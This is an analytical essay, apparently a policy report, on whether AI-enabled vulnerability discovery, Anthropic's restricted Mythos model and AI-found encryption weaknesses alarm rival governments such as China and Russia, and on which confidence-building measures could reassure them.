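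The argument is stronger for germs that don't pass from person to person, such as anthrax. An attacker could use them without infecting its own cities and would mainly have to protect its soldiers. In 1998 the Pentagon began vaccinating its troops against anthrax and planned to cover all 2.4 million. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the vaccine was almost certainly a precaution, but the same program in a country with a secret stock of anthrax would be alarming.

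### A closing window

Secret access to a rival's networks is valuable only until the rival finds the intruder or repairs the flaw. In *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev define a cyber weapon's persistence as the chance that it will still work later if its owner doesn't use it now. When persistence is low, the owner has more reason to strike early. AI that repairs software faster lowers persistence, so it could lead a rival to attack sooner.

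A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a government expects a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis in which its access would be worth 100 points. If the access has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, keeping it is worth about 47 points. If that chance falls to 50 percent, the value drops to about 9 points. The government would then be tempted by an opportunity to use the access for 20 points, which it would have passed up before.

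However, there has to be an opportunity worth 20 points. In peacetime, shutting down a rival's power grid could bring sanctions or war, so its value is probably far below zero. A government in that position should let its access expire, since an attack would leave it worse off than having no access. This differs from the nuclear case, where a leader who expects to lose most of the country's missiles to a surprise attack could lose the means of deterring the enemy. A spy agency that loses a foothold can usually look for another. Max Smeets, who studies military hacking, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that the short life of cyber weapons favors great powers, which have the staff and money to keep replacing them.

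The weapons also last longer than many people assume. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 tools for exploiting flaws that software makers didn't know about. The tools stayed usable for almost seven years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders independently found only about 6 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile in a year. AI has probably made rediscovery more common since then, given that the two companies separately found the same PHP flaws.

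The clearest case of hackers rushing to beat a repair comes from early 2021. A group that the United States later linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been secretly reading email through previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. In late February, days before Microsoft released its repair, the group began breaking into servers almost indiscriminately, and it and other hackers soon broke into servers at tens of thousands of organizations. Microsoft had told some security partners about the flaws in advance and investigated whether one of them had leaked the information. So an approaching repair can make intruders more active. But these hackers used the remaining time to leave themselves ways back in, and did not try to shut down hospitals or power plants.

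States that held more dangerous access have mostly given it up without using it. *The New York Times* reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed and war followed. Washington shelved the plan after the talks succeeded in 2015, even though such access decays when unused. After American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon and removed its software from hundreds of routers, the group resumed breaking in, but no city lost power.

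These cases come from peacetime. A government that expected war over Taiwan within days could reason differently, because an attack would then be useful and the other side would probably retaliate anyway. Nobody knows how strong the temptation to attack would be. Rushing to repair every power company's software during such a crisis would be riskier than making the same repairs over the years before it.

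In practice, repairs are slow. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organizations search for flaws with its Claude Mythos model, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck in November. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. At a rate of 217 fixes every seven months, maintainers would need about 13 years to clear the rest. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because the work should speed up and some of the reports may be trivial or already dealt with. But many of these flaws will stay unfixed for a long time.

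Slow repair gives foreign intruders less reason to hurry, because they can expect other flaws to remain when one is fixed. It also gives criminals longer to find the same flaws. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter in which a group of technology companies urged faster action. The companies called the present a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Faster repair would be better for nearly everyone, including most people in the intruders' own countries. But as long as thousands of flaws remain, it matters a great deal who knows about them.

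### Who can use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release its Mythos model to the public. Instead, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, it offered a limited version for defensive work to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It promised $100 million of free use, after which approved participants would pay. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access. Chinese companies did not, and Anthropic doesn't officially offer any of its models in China.

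On June 12 the U.S. Commerce Department narrowed access further by ordering Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Fortune reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company responded by suspending the models for everyone. For a while, even close American allies could not use them.

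China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, whom ChinaTalk quotes, made the most detailed complaint about Glasswing. They wrote that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same free software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws early and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them alone and would stay exposed for longer.

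This is partly right. Mythos found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program for handling video, and a Chinese company can install that patch like anyone else. The disadvantage lasts from when a Glasswing member learns of a flaw until the repair becomes public. Thousands of reports are still open, so this could take a long time for some flaws. Chinese companies also can't use Mythos to search their own software for flaws, and nobody else will publish repairs for it.

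It was sensible to limit access to a model that can also be used to attack. But this gave a group of American companies and friendly governments early knowledge of everyone's weaknesses, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the group intends to attack.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A flaw in encryption matters more because it takes years to repair. Much online banking and shopping relies on RSA, which works because multiplication is hard to reverse. It's easy to multiply 17 by 23 and get 391, but ordinary computers can't recover two secret primes from their product when each is hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer could, if someone built one, so standards bodies have developed post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

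On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of American national security systems to move to post-quantum methods at once, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the main American post-quantum standards. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

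Neither the companies nor the government named the affected cryptographic methods. They also didn't say whether the findings break those methods or only weaken the assumptions behind them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The secret findings are separate from the papers Anthropic had published on November 30. Those papers describe a theoretical attack on some of the newer, post-quantum methods, and the attack requires a quantum computer that doesn't exist.

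The American government seems to have had a head start of several months. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a report by the news site Axios that private talks between AI companies and the NSA began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did. American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work.

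Chinese officials have reason to be uneasy about this. Spy agencies record encrypted messages hoping to read them later, so moving to better encryption next year won't protect what China sent last year. The danger could even extend to China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If American intelligence could read the messages that tell Chinese missile crews where to move their launchers, it would know where to aim a first strike. Nobody has reported anything like that, and armed forces often protect such messages with their own methods. But this is where an AI defense comes closest to what McNamara worried about, because a country could use the knowledge that protects its own secrets to find another country's weapons.

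The public warning is some evidence of good intentions. An agency that mainly wanted to read other countries' messages would have kept quiet, because the warning also encourages foreigners to change their encryption. The warning is weaker evidence about whether the agency is keeping other findings secret.

Earlier history supports both readings. In the 1970s, IBM designed an encryption standard for the American government and discovered a powerful way to attack such designs. The NSA, which already knew the technique, wanted it kept secret, and IBM quietly made the standard resistant to it. Until academic researchers rediscovered the technique around 1990, outsiders couldn't fully explain the strength of the cipher the public was using. In the 2000s, however, the NSA promoted a method for generating random numbers that almost certainly had a back door, and American officials withdrew it as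 a standard after Edward Snowden's leaks. A foreign government that remembers both episodes can't easily tell which of them a current case resembles.

American exclusivity also has limits, because Chinese researchers are searching for encryption flaws with AI too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. Those were experimental designs, so the work doesn't show that Chinese models could match the secret American findings.

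### What rival governments have said

Chinese officials have objected to American AI, but mainly to its use in attacks. In March, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" when asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search China's power grids for exploitable flaws (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Her complaint was about planned attacks, so it would also apply if the same work were done without AI.

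The most senior official to react was Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find large numbers of flaws, and that this seriously endangered China's infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. He also criticized foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called for AI to be an international public good.

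Chinese officials seem to have been blunter in private. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that they feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and were preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted first. They also asked why Anthropic denied China the model for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Bloomberg report relies on unnamed people, but it fits what Chen published. If it is accurate, Glasswing is the best example so far of a defensive AI program that worried a rival. The officials worried about the model's power to attack and their own exclusion from it, and there is no sign that they objected to American hospitals becoming safer.

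Beijing has complained more readily about attempts to hold back its own AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). In November, after Britain's cybersecurity agency predicted that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028, another spokesperson accused Britain of looking for a pretext to curb Chinese AI. She added that cyber risks from AI were a global challenge that needed new United Nations rules (杨, 2026, *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK*).

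Neither China nor Russia appears to have protested officially about the cryptography findings in the first days after the announcement. Chinese state television, covering Anthropic's earlier, published papers, told viewers that current encryption was still safe and that there was no need to panic (王, 2026, *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障*). A report in China's Science and Technology Daily was more suspicious (胡, 2026, *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*). 胡 noticed that the American statements of December 2 used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries", and correctly concluded that there were findings beyond the published papers. But 胡 treats this as a puzzle about what the Americans had found and makes no accusation.

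There is no known Russian protest against another country's software repairs or its move to better encryption. RT published *OpenAI и Anthropic рассказали об уязвимостях в алгоритмах защиты интернета* ("OpenAI and Anthropic described vulnerabilities in the algorithms that protect the internet", 2026) in a section called "No politics". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said in October that some countries were set on militarizing AI and that Russia had to be ready, but he was talking about weapons.

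A few days of silence are weak evidence that a government is unworried. Suppose a worried government would protest within a week 20 percent of the time and an unworried one 5 percent of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the government was worried should lower that estimate only to about 46 percent after a silent week. A government may also keep quiet because it is looking for the same weaknesses or hoping to steal them. And it can't complain that repairs have shut out its hackers without admitting that they were inside. The objections to Golden Dome came more than three months after Trump ordered it, so objections to the cryptography findings could still come.

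### What could reassure them

Publication is the most convincing reassurance, because a rival can check it without trusting anyone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature method called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use, so publishing them was easy. The December findings concern encryption that people rely on now, and publishing the methods could help criminals before anyone had time to switch. The companies could still promise to publish by a certain date, or once most of the internet has switched, and outsiders could hold them to that promise.

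Joint standards also reduce the need for trust. When the United States wanted a new cipher in the late 1990s, it held an open contest and chose a Belgian design, which became AES, after researchers around the world had tried to break it. China is now doing something similar. In September it published 119 proposed designs for researchers worldwide to test, and the team in Finland and China compiled 556 findings within two months. If American and Chinese researchers routinely attack each other's proposed standards in public, each government has less reason to fear that the other knows a secret way to break them.

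Governments could work out common rules at the United Nations, where a permanent forum on security in cyberspace met for the first time in July. China submitted a position paper on cyber governance to the forum, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (2026). Such a forum moves slowly and can't verify much, but it could agree on a modest rule, such as a limit on how long a government may withhold a dangerous flaw from the people who can repair it.

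Sharing the tools is harder. The United States is unlikely to give China a model that can break into computers, and China might not trust one if offered it. Peskov warned in July that foreign technology could contain "traps". Sharing the repairs that the tools produce is more realistic, because people can read through a repair and be sure what it will do, which nobody can do with a large AI model.

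Advance notice works well for drills but less well for software flaws. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have told each other at least a day before launching a long-range missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Governments could do the same before large evacuation exercises or deliberate shutdowns of part of a power grid. But advance notice of a software flaw gives the recipient the means to exploit it before it is fixed. Microsoft used to give security companies, including Chinese ones, sample attack code before it released fixes. In 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped doing this for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, as China does. Telling everyone about a flaw when the fix is released is safer and treats them equally.

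Mazarr adds that the United States could offer broader reassurance by showing restraint in how it uses new AI-enabled abilities, so that others don't conclude it means to subjugate them. He also suggests cooperating against dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Restraint builds trust slowly, but it addresses fears about offensive uses of AI, which better defenses can't do.

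The measures differ a great deal in how much reassurance they need:

| Measure | Could it blunt retaliation? | Could it aid an attack? | Could others share it? | What would reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published software repairs | Only retaliation by hacking | Slightly, since they reveal flaws in computers without the update | Yes, at almost no cost | Release to everyone at the same time |
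| Private lists of unrepaired flaws | No | Yes, until the repairs arrive | Only at some risk | Deadlines for repair and publication |
| Flaw-finding AI with restricted access | Perhaps, if it could break into military command systems | Yes | The repairs, more easily than the model | Public repairs and access for more defenders |
| Post-quantum encryption | No | Hardly, though it shuts out foreign spies | Yes, through public standards | Joint standards and open testing |
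| Secret knowledge of weak encryption | Perhaps, if it helped locate missiles | Yes | Yes, once most users have switched | Early warning and a date for publication |
| Disease surveillance | Only biological retaliation, and only partly | Hardly | Yes, both methods and results | Published results and prompt notice of outbreaks |
| Large vaccine stocks against a rare germ | Only biological retaliation | Yes, if the owner also has the germ | Yes, if there are enough doses | A public explanation and doses for other countries |
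| Manual controls and recovery drills | Only retaliation by hacking | No | The methods, but not the equipment | Notice before large drills |
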